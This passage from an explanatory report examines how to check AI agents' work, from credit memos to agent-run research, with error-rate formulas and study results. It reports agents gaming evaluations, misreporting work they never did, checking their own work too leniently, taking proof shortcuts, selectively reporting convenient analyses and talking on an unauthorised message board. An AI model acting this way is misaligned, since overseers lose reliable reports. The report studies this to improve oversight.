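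Choosing a second model from another family may not help much. In one set of tests, Gorbett and colleagues read judgements from the models' internal activity instead of their written answers. Mixing families lowered the correlation between paired models from 0.36 to 0.26, but mixed pairs accepted the same false claim 8.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.8 per cent for pairs from one family. When the researchers read the activity another way, mixed pairs did slightly worse.

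The formula shows why accuracy can matter more than variety. If both agents miss 10 per cent of errors, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the surviving errors from 42 to 33 in 1,000. But if the agent from the other family misses 15 per cent, 43 survive even at the lower correlation. Ross and colleagues found a similar limit among trading models, where adding more models did not remove the behaviour they shared.

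Combining the eleven systems in Litvak's study raised the number of errors found from 71 to 93, but the systems missed the same errors more often than chance would predict. All eleven missed 7 per cent of the errors, compared with the roughly 0.015 per cent expected if their misses had been independent. Running the same model three times found no additional errors.

A lender should look into a warning even if only one checking agent raises it, because a majority vote can discard a correct answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, so the vote discarded a correct answer on about 14 per cent of questions. Looking into every warning means more false alarms, but the lender can limit them by requiring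 each warning to cite the line in the filing that supports it.

Gorbett and colleagues also offer a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The lender asks two agents separately whether they accept each of two opposite claims, such as "the debt ratio is above 7.0" and "the debt ratio is 7.0 or below". If both agents accept both claims, they share at least one error. In the tests, this method exposed between 30 and 78 per cent of the false claims that both models had accepted in writing, depending on the data. It wouldn't expose the period mismatch, because agents that use the wrong EBITDA would consistently reject the first claim and accept the second.

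### Dividing the checks between agents and people

The evidence supports giving agents the checks they can do by running code or comparing records, and saving people's time for judging plausibility, purpose and context.

| Type of error | Who is more likely to find it | Example in a credit memo |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty code or formula | Agent | The repayment schedule leaves out one payment |
| Arithmetic error | Agent with software | Total debt doesn't equal the sum of the loans |
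| Disagreement between records | Agent | The log shows that the model used an old version of a filing |
| Implausible result | Person | Earnings fall by half but the debt ratio stays the same |
| Wrong question | Person | The memo assesses the parent company, but a subsidiary is borrowing |
| Missing context | Person | The borrower is about to lose its largest customer |
| Omission that leaves the text coherent | Often neither | The memo doesn't mention a lawsuit |
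| Consistent analysis of the wrong evidence | Often neither | Every section relies on earnings for the year to June |

The last two rows are the least certain because none of these studies gave people and agents the same planted errors. The claim that both miss them combines separate results. Every system in Litvak's test missed the same seven omissions, and people in the medical-journal trials missed about two-thirds of the major errors planted in finished papers. Someone with the right experience might still notice an omission, such as a memo that doesn't mention lawsuits.

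Asking another agent to read the same memo does little to catch omissions or a consistent analysis of the wrong evidence. To catch omissions, an analyst can list what the memo must contain before seeing the draft, and an agent can then check the draft for every item. To catch analysis based on the wrong evidence, someone has to go back to the filings and recalculate the main figures.

Agents can also make errors easier for people to see. The scientist at the synchrotron noticed the faulty step size because an agent had plotted the actual measurements. A lender could have an agent chart the borrower's earnings for each quarter and mark the date of the debt figure. The analyst would then see the fall in earnings after June and the six-month gap that doesn't show in the ratio of 6.0.

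## How much checking is enough?

Another minute of checking is worthwhile if it is likely to save more than a minute of trouble later. Lijo turned this idea into a formula for the best checking time, which depends on how often drafts are wrong, how quickly a reviewer finds errors, and how much trouble a missed error causes. If the law requires a review, the reviewer has to do it regardless of the formula.

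### The best checking time

In Lijo's model, an agent writes a draft and a reviewer spends V minutes checking it. Four other quantities matter:

- q is the chance that the draft contains an error.
- κ (the Greek letter kappa) is the average number of minutes the reviewer takes to find an error that is there.
- R is the number of minutes needed to repair an error the reviewer has found.
- c is the cost of an escaped error, also in minutes.

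If the draft contains an error, the chance that the reviewer finds it within V minutes is:

1 − exp(−V/κ)

If κ is 5, for example, five minutes of checking finds 63 per cent of errors, ten minutes finds 86 per cent and fifteen minutes finds 95 per cent. Each extra minute finds fewer errors than the one before.

Finding an error saves c − R minutes, because the reviewer pays for a repair instead of letting the error escape. When the reviewer starts, each minute of checking therefore saves an average of q(c − R)/κ minutes. Checking pays only if this is more than one, which means that q has to be above a threshold:

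q† = κ / (c − R)

Above the threshold, the reviewer should continue until another minute of checking saves only a minute. The best checking time, where ln is the natural logarithm, is:

V = κ ln(q / q†)

In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes and an escaped error takes up 600 minutes. The threshold is therefore 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85 per cent. The table applies the formula to different error rates.

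| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Share of errors the reviewer misses | Drafts with an escaped error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 2.8% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 8.5% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 85% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 100% | 0.5% |

An agent that makes errors in 1 per cent of drafts instead of 10 per cent saves the reviewer more than 11 minutes per draft, but just as many errors escape (last column). The reviewer stops when the remaining chance of an error falls to 0.85 per cent, a threshold that depends on κ, R and c, not on the agent. With a better agent, the reviewer reaches that threshold sooner. Fewer errors escape only when the agent's own error rate is below it.

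Making errors easier to find improves the result more reliably. If links to the filings halved κ to 2.5 minutes, the threshold would also halve, to 0.42 per cent. At an error rate of 10 per cent, the reviewer would spend about 8 minutes per draft instead of 12 and miss half as many errors.

### The cost of trusting an agent too much

A reviewer has to estimate the error rate, and a wrong estimate can be harmful. Suppose 10 per cent of drafts contain an error, but the reviewer believes only 1 per cent do and so checks each draft for less than a minute instead of 12. Including the time no longer spent fixing errors, this appears to save about 12 minutes per draft.

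But errors now escape in 8.5 per cent of drafts instead of 0.85 per cent. At 600 minutes each, the extra errors add an average of almost 46 minutes per draft, which leaves a net loss of 33.5 minutes. A firm that measures only its reviewers' time would record a gain, especially if a client or another department deals with the errors.

The opposite mistake does much less harm. A reviewer who overestimates the error rate tenfold wastes only about 7 minutes per draft. When reviewers are unsure of the error rate, it is therefore safer to assume a high one, although automation bias tends to make them assume a low one.

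### When a reviewer can stop checking

To justify not checking, a firm needs good evidence that the error rate is below the threshold. If the rate is q, the chance that k drafts in a row contain no errors is (1 − q)ᵏ. For 95 per cent confidence, that chance must be no more than 5 per cent when q equals the threshold. In Lijo's example, the firm would have to audit 352 drafts and find no errors.

The calculation assumes that the audit finds every error. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) shows how to allow for an imperfect audit. Ruling out an error rate of 5 per cent takes about 59 clean reviews if the auditor misses nothing, but about 119 if the auditor misses half the errors. By the same method, an auditor who misses half the errors would need 706 clean drafts instead of 352.

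A sample can also make a good agent look bad. An agent with half the threshold error rate would have only a 22 per cent chance of producing 352 clean drafts in a row. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on sampling in company audits, warns auditors that a sample can make a control look either more or less effective than it is.

For large loans, a lender may never collect enough evidence to stop checking credit memos. Suppose an escaped error costs an average of $100,000 and an analyst's time costs $100 an hour, so that c is 60,000 minutes. If the other values stay the same and 10 per cent of memos contain an error, the best checking time rises only from 12 to 35 minutes. But the lender would need about 36,000 clean memos from the same agents doing the same kind of work before it could stop checking.

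### An experiment with a checking agent

Lijo tested two of the model's predictions on a checking agent running on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each draft it checked was a short brief giving the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies, nine figures in all. The agent could look up lines from the companies' SEC filings, and nine lookups were enough to check every figure. Some drafts contained one planted error, such as a figure from an earlier period.

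In the agent's instructions, a lookup counted as 3 minutes and a missed error as 600. Checking everything in a draft came to 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile if more than 4.5 per cent of drafts were wrong (27/600).

When Lijo told the agent the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, as the model predicts. But in 96 per cent of reviews it looked up either none or all of the nine figures in the draft, and it switched from none to all at an error rate between 2 and 5 per cent.

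Lijo then took 40 drafts from a set with a 30 per cent error rate and told the agent the rate was 3 per cent. The agent checked an average of 7 fewer of the 9 figures than when it knew the true rate, and 22.5 per cent of briefs still contained a wrong figure, compared with none before. Based on the time values in its instructions, the agent saved about 21 minutes per draft but lost 135 minutes later.

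In another set of 40 reviews, Lijo added an instruction to treat claims about past accuracy as unverified, but in 26 of them the agent described the 3 per cent figure as unverified and still checked nothing. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed an error, it corrected the error. A lender should therefore set the number of figures a checking agent must look up, instead of telling it how reliable the other agents are and letting it decide how many to check.

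The experiment is good evidence that false reassurance can make a checking agent inspect less, but it tested only one model on one simple task. The agent was also acting on costs written into its instructions, and a person might respond differently to the same information.

### How far the assumptions hold

Lijo's model assumes that each draft has at most one important error, but a credit memo can easily have more. If the errors are independent and a single search can reveal any of them, the formula still works with q as the average number of errors per memo. An average of two would justify about 27 minutes of checking in Lijo's example. But errors in a memo often aren't independent, because later figures depend on earlier ones. In that case, adding up a separate cost for each error would exaggerate the harm.

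Lijo also assumes that a reviewer searches at a steady rate. When the search could speed up or slow down, the exact formula for checking time no longer held. Over-trust still made the work faster and worse in 11 of 12 comparisons, and never improved it.

Reviewers also tire, so time spent on one memo can make them worse at checking the next. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) modelled a reviewer who tires as an agent sends more actions for approval. Safety was highest when the agent sent only some actions, so asking a person to approve everything could be less safe. This result comes from a simulation, not a study of people. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. If the agents produce more than that, the firm should slow them down, pause less important work or add reviewers.

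The time lost to a missed error is hard to estimate, but a moderate mistake in the estimate doesn't change the best checking time much. If a missed error wastes 1,200 minutes instead of 600, the best checking time at a 10 per cent error rate rises by only 3.5 minutes. A firm can also use its own results to calculate how much time a wrong answer can waste before AI stops being worthwhile. In the experiment with management consultants, those who had AI and a short introduction to prompting saved 11.5 minutes on average but gave wrong answers 24.5 percentage points more often. Lijo calculates that using AI was worthwhile only if a wrong answer wasted less than about 47 minutes (11.5/0.245).

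It matters more whose losses the reviewer considers, because an analyst bears little of the loss on a bad loan. In Lijo's example, suppose the lender loses 600 minutes to an escaped error but the analyst loses only 60. The analyst's threshold is then 5/50, or 10 per cent, so an analyst whose drafts are wrong 10 per cent of the time has no personal reason to check them. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a similar model, in which a small difference in checking skill can make a worker stop checking altogether.

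Another assumption is that checking never damages work that was correct. Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Verification Hurts*, tested AI models that checked and revised their own answers to financial questions. A general instruction to verify the answer recovered 8.1 per cent of the facts that the first draft had missed or got wrong, but spoiled 6.7 per cent of those it had got right. If m is the share of required facts that are missing or wrong, f the share of these that a revision recovers and d the share of correct facts it damages, revising is worthwhile only when:

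m > d / (f + d)

With these averages, at least 45 per cent of the facts would have to be missing or wrong. The researchers' own method revised only drafts that were likely to benefit, pointed the model to the relevant evidence and limited what it could change. It recovered 14.6 per cent and damaged 2.1 per cent. The models were small, so these rates may not apply to current ones. A lender can still avoid much of this risk by having the checking agent report errors without rewriting the memo.

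The most serious problem is that some errors can't be found by searching longer. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated reviews of applications for US food assistance. An AI that compares the documents in a file can detect a wage entered incorrectly, but usually not a job the applicant never mentioned. In the simulation, checking only the AI's warnings brought 19 of 27 jurisdictions below a target error rate, while also searching high-risk cases without warnings brought 26 below it.

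Lijo's model can be extended to include such errors. Let u be the share of errors that a reviewer cannot find with the material available. As long as checking remains worthwhile, the share of drafts with an escaped error becomes:

q† + uq

If 10 per cent of drafts are wrong and a fifth of the errors cannot be found, errors escape in 2.85 per cent of drafts, compared with 0.85 per cent if every error can be found. Halving the agent's error rate lowers the 2.85 per cent to 1.85 per cent, so in this case a better agent does improve quality. More checking time would not reveal the errors that cannot be found, but more evidence might, as the filings do with the period mismatch.

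The source used for checking is sometimes wrong. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) describes a test of AI on financial documents whose answer key contained an incorrect answer. All the automatic checks passed, and two AI models lost marks for giving the correct answer. Ahuja found the mistake only because one result looked implausible.

### Choosing which work to check

Lijo's formula uses the same error rate for every draft, but some drafts are riskier than others. A firm that can identify the riskier drafts can spend less time checking the rest. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems that audited patient records, using each system's stated confidence to decide which cases went to a person. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8 per cent of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5 per cent. To reach a combined accuracy of 76 per cent, people had to review 39.2 per cent of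 GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6 per cent of Sonnet's. A system whose confidence better matches its accuracy therefore needs less review. The study relied on an assumption about how well people would handle the cases sent to them.

Ahuja measured how much output a person would have to review to keep remaining errors below 1 per cent:

| What the AI provides | Output a person must review | Tests in which errors stayed below the limit |
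|---|---|---|
| An answer only | 100% | 20 of 20 |
| Sources and a confidence level | 49% | 17 of 20 |
| Sources, confidence and a second check by the AI | 44% | 16 of 20 |

Asking the AI for sources and confidence levels halved the amount of review, but errors exceeded the limit in three of the 20 tests. For a large loan, that risk is too high to let the reviewer skip the half of a memo that the AI marked as confident. The AI's second check nearly doubled the running time and saved little further review.

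Pointing reviewers to a specific problem can save even more time. In Chohlas-Wood's simulation, reviewing high-risk cases without using AI warnings typically cost about seven times as much as using risk scores and warnings together. Part of this difference comes from the assumption that checking a warning takes 5 minutes, while checking a whole category, such as earned income, takes 10.

Disagreement between agents can be a misleading guide to what needs checking, because agents that rely on the same bad evidence may agree on a wrong answer. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni and Kurni, 2026) modelled nine agents voting on a yes-or-no question. Each agent was normally wrong 20 per cent of the time, but in 10 per cent of cases they all relied on the same bad evidence. If that evidence made each agent wrong 80 per cent of the time,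 checking close votes left errors in 7.9 per cent of cases, compared with 9.1 per cent with the same number of random checks.

When the bad evidence made each agent wrong 90 per cent of the time, checking close votes left errors in 10.0 per cent of cases, compared with 9.4 per cent for checking at random. Checking unanimous votes first worked best, leaving errors in 6.7 per cent. If only one agent in a credit team has opened the accounts, a reviewer should therefore not skip a figure just because every agent agrees on it.

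How far errors spread also affects what share of the work to review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares the cost of reviewing an action with the expected harm from leaving it unreviewed. If errors don't spread, reviewing either everything or nothing has the lowest total cost. If they do, reviewing some actions can have the lowest total cost even when the harm from a single action is less than the cost of reviewing it, because each unreviewed error can affect later work.

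### Where to check a team's work

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, tested whether it is better to check early or late. The first of four agents extracted figures from company filings, the second analysed them, the third wrote a report and the fourth reviewed it. The researchers changed 346 of the extracted figures before passing them to the second agent. Software then compared the numbers with the correct values, either after every handoff or only at the end.

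| When the software checked | Wrong figures in the final report |
|---|---|
| Never | 60.7% |
| Only at the end | 58.4% |
| After every handoff | 16.2% |

The comparison exaggerates the value of early checks, because the software could send corrections to later agents but couldn't correct the finished report. In a fairer comparison from the same study, GPT-4o had no access to the filings and flagged 72.0 per cent of the wrong figures immediately after extraction and 50.9 per cent in the final report. This supports checking figures before other agents turn them into ratios and prose. However, all the errors entered at the first step, so the study can't show how many later mistakes an early check would miss.

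Lijo's formula can help divide a reviewer's time between the first handoff and the finished memo. This extension is this reference's own, and its figures are invented. Suppose the filings agent introduces an error in 10 per cent of credit memos, and the later agents introduce one in another 5 per cent. At the first handoff, κ is 5 minutes and a repair takes 10. In the finished memo, κ is 15 minutes because the error is harder to recognise, and a repair takes 40 because more of the work depends on it. The loss from an escaped error is still 600 minutes.

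| Where the reviewer checks | Best checking time | Memos with an escaped error | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First handoff only | 12.3 minutes | 5.8% | 48.3 minutes |
| Finished memo only | 25.8 minutes | 2.7% | 46.8 minutes |
| Both | 7.9 + 14.5 minutes | 2.7% | 41.1 minutes |

Checking only the first handoff is quick but misses everything that goes wrong afterwards. Checking at the first handoff and again at the end has the lowest total cost, counting checking, repairs and escaped errors. No fewer errors escape than with a final check alone, but the early check removes errors while they cost little to find and repair, which leaves less work for the final one.

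The best division depends on where errors start. If the later agents made no errors, the reviewer would need only the early check. The calculation also assumes that the final check has an independent chance of finding what the early one missed. If the same analyst does both in the same way, the final check will add less.

### Using a sample to test whether checking is enough

Rechecking a sample can show whether reviewers are spending enough time, even though it corrects few errors directly. To interpret the result, the lender needs to know how many errors the recheck itself misses.

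Two analysts can separately recheck the same memos to estimate how many errors reviewers miss. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) uses the overlap between reviewers' findings to estimate what they all missed. Suppose each analyst finds four errors that the other misses, and both find the same four others. If they work independently, the estimated number missed by both is 4 × 4 / 4, or four. That makes 16 errors in total, and each analyst found half of them. If the analysts tend to overlook the same errors, the true total is higher.

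The next example, also devised for this report, combines that estimate with Lijo's formula. A lender approves 2,000 memos a year after review. One of the analysts rechecks a random 200 and finds errors in four, or 2 per cent. Since this analyst finds only half the errors, the estimated error rate is 4 per cent, or about 80 memos a year. The sample is small, so even if the estimate of one-half is exact, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1.1 to 10 per cent.

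With the values in Lijo's example, a reviewer who checks for the best length of time lets errors escape in only 0.85 per cent of memos. The lender's estimate is well above this, which suggests that its reviewers are stopping too early. The extra time needed per memo is:

5 × ln(4 / 0.85) ≈ 8 minutes

Over 2,000 memos, this adds about 260 hours of checking. The extra checking should prevent about 63 escaped errors and save roughly 620 hours after repairs, so it is worthwhile.

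Before adding those hours, the lender should look at the errors in the sample. If they are wrong figures that a reviewer could have caught by checking the filings, more time should help. If they involve facts missing from the reviewer's documents, the lender should provide better evidence instead.

The sample also has to represent the work. Chatrath and colleagues warn against counting repeated runs of one case as separate cases, and recommend allowing for groups of cases from the same customer. Ten memos about one borrower therefore provide less information than ten about different borrowers. The lender should test any new checking rule on memos it didn't use to design the rule, because a rule that fits one sample can fail on the next.

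## How much supervision does research carried out by agents need?

Research by agents needs little human supervision when a computer can check every step, as it can with a formal proof. It needs much more when agents analyse data, because a convincing paper can misreport what the agents did or present the most convenient of many possible results. To judge such work, a reviewer needs the code and a record of the agents' steps as well as the paper, and someone has to settle parts of the method before the agents start.

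### When agents produce more than people can review

Gusev and Bernal Neira of Purdue University tested how much research AI agents could do with almost no direction. They gave groups of agents papers, software, a scope ranging from one topic to a whole field, and an instruction to keep making correct and useful progress. They supplied no scientific ideas and corrected no results. The agents chose the problems, and an agent with no memory of the work had to review each result.

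Within a few weeks, the agents produced material for 45 potential papers in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science, including 22 complete drafts. They also proposed eight programmes of laboratory experiments in catalysis. The researchers paid $800 a month for subscriptions. At three working days per item, one person would need about 160 working days, or more than seven months, to review all 53 items in full. The researchers think three days is probably too short for a paper-length draft.

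The researchers have checked part of the output themselves and found no major scientific error there. A computer has also checked proofs of some results, but the researchers haven't yet confirmed that those proofs establish what the drafts claim.

The agents caught some serious errors on their own. In one project, they wrote software to calculate limits on the best possible solution to an optimisation problem, with a checker to confirm each limit. They first reported confirmed limits for 269 of 289 test problems. Agents later audited the work and found that the checker had accepted steps it should have rejected. Only 188 limits passed when the agents rechecked the old records, and a new run with repaired software confirmed 203. None of the limits turned out to be false, but the evidence for many was invalid.

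Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 scientists in the US and UK by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Of those who save time with AI, 46 per cent spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output. The survey measures how long they check, but not whether they check enough.

Suggesting an answer can take far less time than confirming it. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* describes a team at Imperial College London that spent nearly ten years finding out how certain drug-resistant bacteria pass on their resistance. In 2024, the company's Co-Scientist agent produced five possible explanations in two days and ranked the team's unpublished explanation first. The guess was impressive, but the team knew it was right only because of their years of work.

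### Why the finished paper isn't enough

A reviewer who reads only the finished paper may be unable to tell faulty agent research from sound research. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested this with projects from two systems that automate machine-learning research. An AI auditor checked for four faults: choosing unsuitable test datasets, letting test data leak into training, misusing performance measures, and reporting only the most favourable results. Half of the projects contained the fault the auditor was checking for.

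| What the auditor received | Correct verdicts | Faults found | False alarms on sound projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper only | 51% | 47% | 44% |
| Paper, trace and code | 74% | 78% | 30% |

When the auditor had only the paper, it did about as well as a coin toss. Adding the trace and code helped a lot, but if one project in ten had a fault, only about 22 per cent of the auditor's warnings would be right, so a person would still have to investigate each one. The researchers inserted some of the faults themselves. The auditor ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, and a current model might do better.

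In one of their experiments, the AI Scientist v2, one of the two systems, chose among five versions of a project. When the versions with the best training results also had the best test results, it chose the top version 82 per cent of the time and never chose the bottom one. The researchers then reversed the test results, so that the bottom version had the best, and left the training results alone. The system now chose the bottom version 49 per cent of the time. Choosing by test results favours versions that scored well by luck, and readers of the paper see only the chosen version.

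A more recent test covers the whole research process. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked nine agents to write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. Scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed the research directions and set the conditions for a good follow-up. The agents knew these conditions in advance, including a rule that every number had to match an entry in the logs.

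None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check. In 90 papers the text didn't match the code, in 85 the numbers didn't match the records, and 68 reported work the agents hadn't done. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents never passed.

These results look much worse than Gusev and Bernal Neira's, but the standards were different. The two researchers looked for major errors in part of a mostly theoretical body of work. In the benchmark, a single breach was enough to fail a paper. GPT-6 Astra satisfied about 98 per cent of the individual integrity requirements.

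Agents often checked their own work too leniently, which helps explain the failures. Lee and colleagues found this in 58 of the 64 traces they read. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four types of model at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then based its completion check on that schedule, so the check reported that all 41 runs were complete even though four planned runs were missing. A reviewer could find this gap only by comparing the runs with the original plan.

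Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, examined 256 numerical claims from 18 of the same papers. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run. The $200 million of EBITDA in the credit memo is the same kind of error, because the filing gives that number for a different period.

Searching the files for a number is therefore an unreliable check, since in this sample it would have accepted 87 to 95 per cent of the misattributed numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote software that also tests whether the words around a number identify the right result. Of the 85 numbers it certified, people judged 78 to be properly supported. But it certified only about a quarter of all the numbers, and most of the rest were properly supported too, so a failed match is a reason for a reviewer to check the number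 but doesn't prove an error.

The count of 114 failures also depends on which AI model judges the papers. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a different model grade 30 of them, it passed twice as many as the benchmark's judge had. The evidence that many papers misreport their results is strong, but the exact share is uncertain.

Agents also inflate results when they score their own work. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) first let agents improve scientific machine-learning models and report their own scores. In five of 12 tasks, the agents gamed the evaluation, for instance by testing on a favourable part of the data or writing the desired outputs directly into the program.

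In the main study, the researchers withheld the test data from the agents. A separate agent scored each result, and another inspected the trace for cheating. The inspectors flagged no runs. In the earlier trial, inspectors from three model families had caught every known case of cheating. The researchers had also repaired the tasks' data and instructions, so separate scoring may not explain the whole improvement. A firm can apply the same rule to trading strategies by withholding the data used to judge a strategy from the agent that designs it.

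Supervisors also need to watch for unplanned contact between agents. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a security test had communicated on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI had disclosed the incident in July. It is unconfirmed who first noticed the board, or when.

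### Opposite conclusions from the same data

Even an accurate report can mislead, because the same data often support several reasonable analyses. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents four disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Agents working on the same question had the same data and the same instruction to analyse them rigorously. The only difference was a short paragraph that gave each agent one of two opposing beliefs. Each agent tried 100 statistical models and chose one to report.

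Agents with a favourable view of immigration tended to report that it increased support for the welfare state, and agents with an unfavourable view tended to report that it reduced support. The gap between the two groups was 72 per cent as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views who had analysed the same data. A smaller gap remained even in data scrambled to remove any real relationship.

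The agents reached these conclusions through choices that a statistician could defend. Two agents found almost the same negative relationship between immigration and support for welfare. One took it as evidence that immigration reduces support. The other suspected that it reflected differences between countries, and adjusted its model to compare each country only with itself. The agents' beliefs affected which models they tried and which result they reported.

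Three people with doctoral-level training in statistics assessed each of 40 analyses, and at least two of the three found no major error in 31. An AI reviewer passed 137 of all 160 analyses. The human reviewers often disagreed, so the figure of 31 is uncertain, but the analyses that passed included some on both sides of each question.

Checking each analysis more carefully can't solve this problem. A reviewer can confirm that the method is reasonable and the arithmetic correct without learning whether 99 other reasonable models gave a different answer. Agents also make it quick and cheap to try many models, since each of these analyses took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68.

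Investment research is especially exposed because it depends on assumptions that reasonable analysts dispute. Suppose the company in the earlier valuation example, which will produce $10 million of cash next year, is for sale at $180 million. The table shows the company's value in millions of dollars, calculated with the same formula.

| Discount rate | 1% growth | 2% growth | 3% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
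| 7% | 167 | 200 | 250 |
| 8% | 143 | 167 | 200 |
| 9% | 125 | 143 | 167 |

The price looks too high in six of the nine cases and attractive in three. An agent that knows its manager wants to buy could choose a discount rate of 8 per cent and growth of 3 per cent, and report a value of $200 million. A reviewer might accept both assumptions without learning that the price looks too high in most of the other cases.

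Trading strategies have the same problem. If a worthless strategy has a 5 per cent chance of looking good in a backtest, and an agent tries 100 such strategies independently, the chance that at least one looks good is 99.4 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰), even if none of the backtests contains an error.

One remedy is to fix the method before anyone sees the results. The plan has to cover which data to use, what to exclude, which model to fit and which result to report, because Miao and colleagues found that the gap between agents persisted after fixing only the quantity to estimate. For a valuation, an investment committee could set the discount rate and growth forecast before the agents begin. If the agents find a good reason to depart from the plan, they can report both results. The firm also needs a trace of every run, because an agent could otherwise try many methods and then write the plan to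 fit the best one.

The other remedy is to run many analyses and report how the results vary. Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, the probability that a plausible analysis would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. If the nine valuations above are equally plausible, a report of $250 million has an m-value of 1/9, or 0.11, and a report of $200 million has an m-value of 3/9, or 0.33.

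To estimate the m-value in real research, they have agents generate and record many plausible analyses. When they applied this method to the human study of immigration, 13.5 per cent of the reported analyses fell among the most extreme 5 per cent. If the researchers' choices had matched the agents' range of analyses, only about 5 per cent would have fallen there.

An extreme result isn't necessarily wrong, since an expert may have a good reason to prefer an unusual method. The m-value also depends on which analyses the agents consider plausible, and agents running on one model may all overlook the same alternative. Someone who knows the business should therefore decide which assumptions belong in the range. A range of $125 million to $250 million is more informative for the investment committee than a polished report that gives a single figure of $200 million.

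### Machine-checked proof

Mathematical proofs need the least supervision because a computer can check them completely. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a mathematician or an agent writes the proof as code, and a small program checks that each step follows from the ones before. Nobody has to trust the agent or follow its reasoning.

Gusev and Bernal Neira recount an example from August 2026. An Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked an unreleased version of Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain points, called the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, all lie on one line. Claude proved that more than 66 per cent of them do, up from the previous best of about 42 per cent. It started with more than 600 ideas and coordinated about 60 other agents. Mathematicians condensed the argument, and a version written in Lean passed the proof checker.

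People must still check that the formal statement means what the paper claims. Lean would accept a proof that every borrower with a debt ratio both above 7 and below 6 will repay, because no such borrower exists. The statement is true but applies to no real loan. A formal proof about the physics of gases had a similar mistake, where a condition referred to a class of objects that contained only the zero function. Lean accepted the proof, and a human reviewer noticed the problem.

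Agents sometimes take shortcuts in Lean proofs. In one group of agents that Gusev and Bernal Neira describe, 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed because of a shortcut in a definition. In another study, an audit rejected 19 of 44 proofs because they used a placeholder that tells Lean to assume a result without proving it. Lean can list every assumption in a proof, which exposes the placeholder. But it can't detect a definition that has changed the meaning of the claim, so someone has to read the statement and its definitions. That is far less work than reading the proof, because they are usually much shorter.

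Little financial research can take this form. A proof can show that an option pricing formula follows from certain assumptions about the market, but people have to judge whether the real market is close enough to those assumptions.

### How much of the work should people review?

One argument for having a person review every result is that scientists are already expected to check their own work and answer for it, and other researchers build on it for that reason. Universal review would also keep people familiar enough with their field to notice when it was heading in the wrong direction or when many models shared a blind spot. A person can also ask whether a correct result is safe to release, which an ordinary check for errors does not cover.

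The argument against requiring human approval is that people can't review agents' work as fast as it is produced. In a few weeks, two researchers with $800 a month produced enough work to need more than seven months of review. Gusev and Bernal Neira warn that a rule requiring human approval would lead people to sign work they hadn't read, since a signature doesn't show whether they read it. Even careful reading misses many errors. Medical reviewers found only about a third of the errors planted to test them.

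A second approach is to review work more closely when its consequences are greater and it is harder to check. People would then spend little time on a minor result with a machine-checked proof and much more on a data analysis behind a large investment. Luthra and colleagues favour this approach for laboratory work, where low-risk decisions would be accepted automatically and people would have to approve judgement calls and anything that affects safety. The approach is also consistent with Lijo's model, in which checking becomes more valuable as the loss from a missed error increases.

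Proportionate review is difficult because nobody can be sure in advance which results will matter. A minor estimate may later be used in deciding a $20 million loan, and the agent or person who called it minor may have been wrong. Proportionate review therefore has to include a new check whenever someone puts a result to a more important use, and random checks of work classed as low-risk. With those additions, it fits the evidence best, because people review the work that machines can't settle and don't have to read everything.

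The case for relying mainly on agents is that they can do checks people rarely have time for. One agent tried to reproduce calculations from 111 published physics papers and raised substantive concerns about roughly two-fifths of them. Agents also found every error that Gusev and Bernal Neira know of in their own experiment. The two researchers argue that a measured error rate is a better basis for trust than a human reviewer's reputation. Experts would check a random sample of the results agents had approved, publish the error rate, and repeat this whenever the models changed.

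Agents' record as reviewers doesn't yet justify that much trust. They were lenient with their own work in most of the benchmark traces, and different models often miss the same errors. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) compared how well teams assessed whether social science research was reproducible. Teams assisted by AI did better than teams led by AI, but no better than teams without AI. Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents caught some errors, but nobody independently reviewed all the agents' output, so we don't know how many they missed.

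An audit could answer that question, but a small one would leave a lot of doubt. Suppose the two researchers fully reviewed a random ten of their 53 items, which would take about 30 working days. If they found no major errors and overlooked none, up to 12 of the 53 could still contain a major error, at 95 per cent confidence. Lowering that limit to five would require reviewing 20 items with the same result, which would take about 60 working days.
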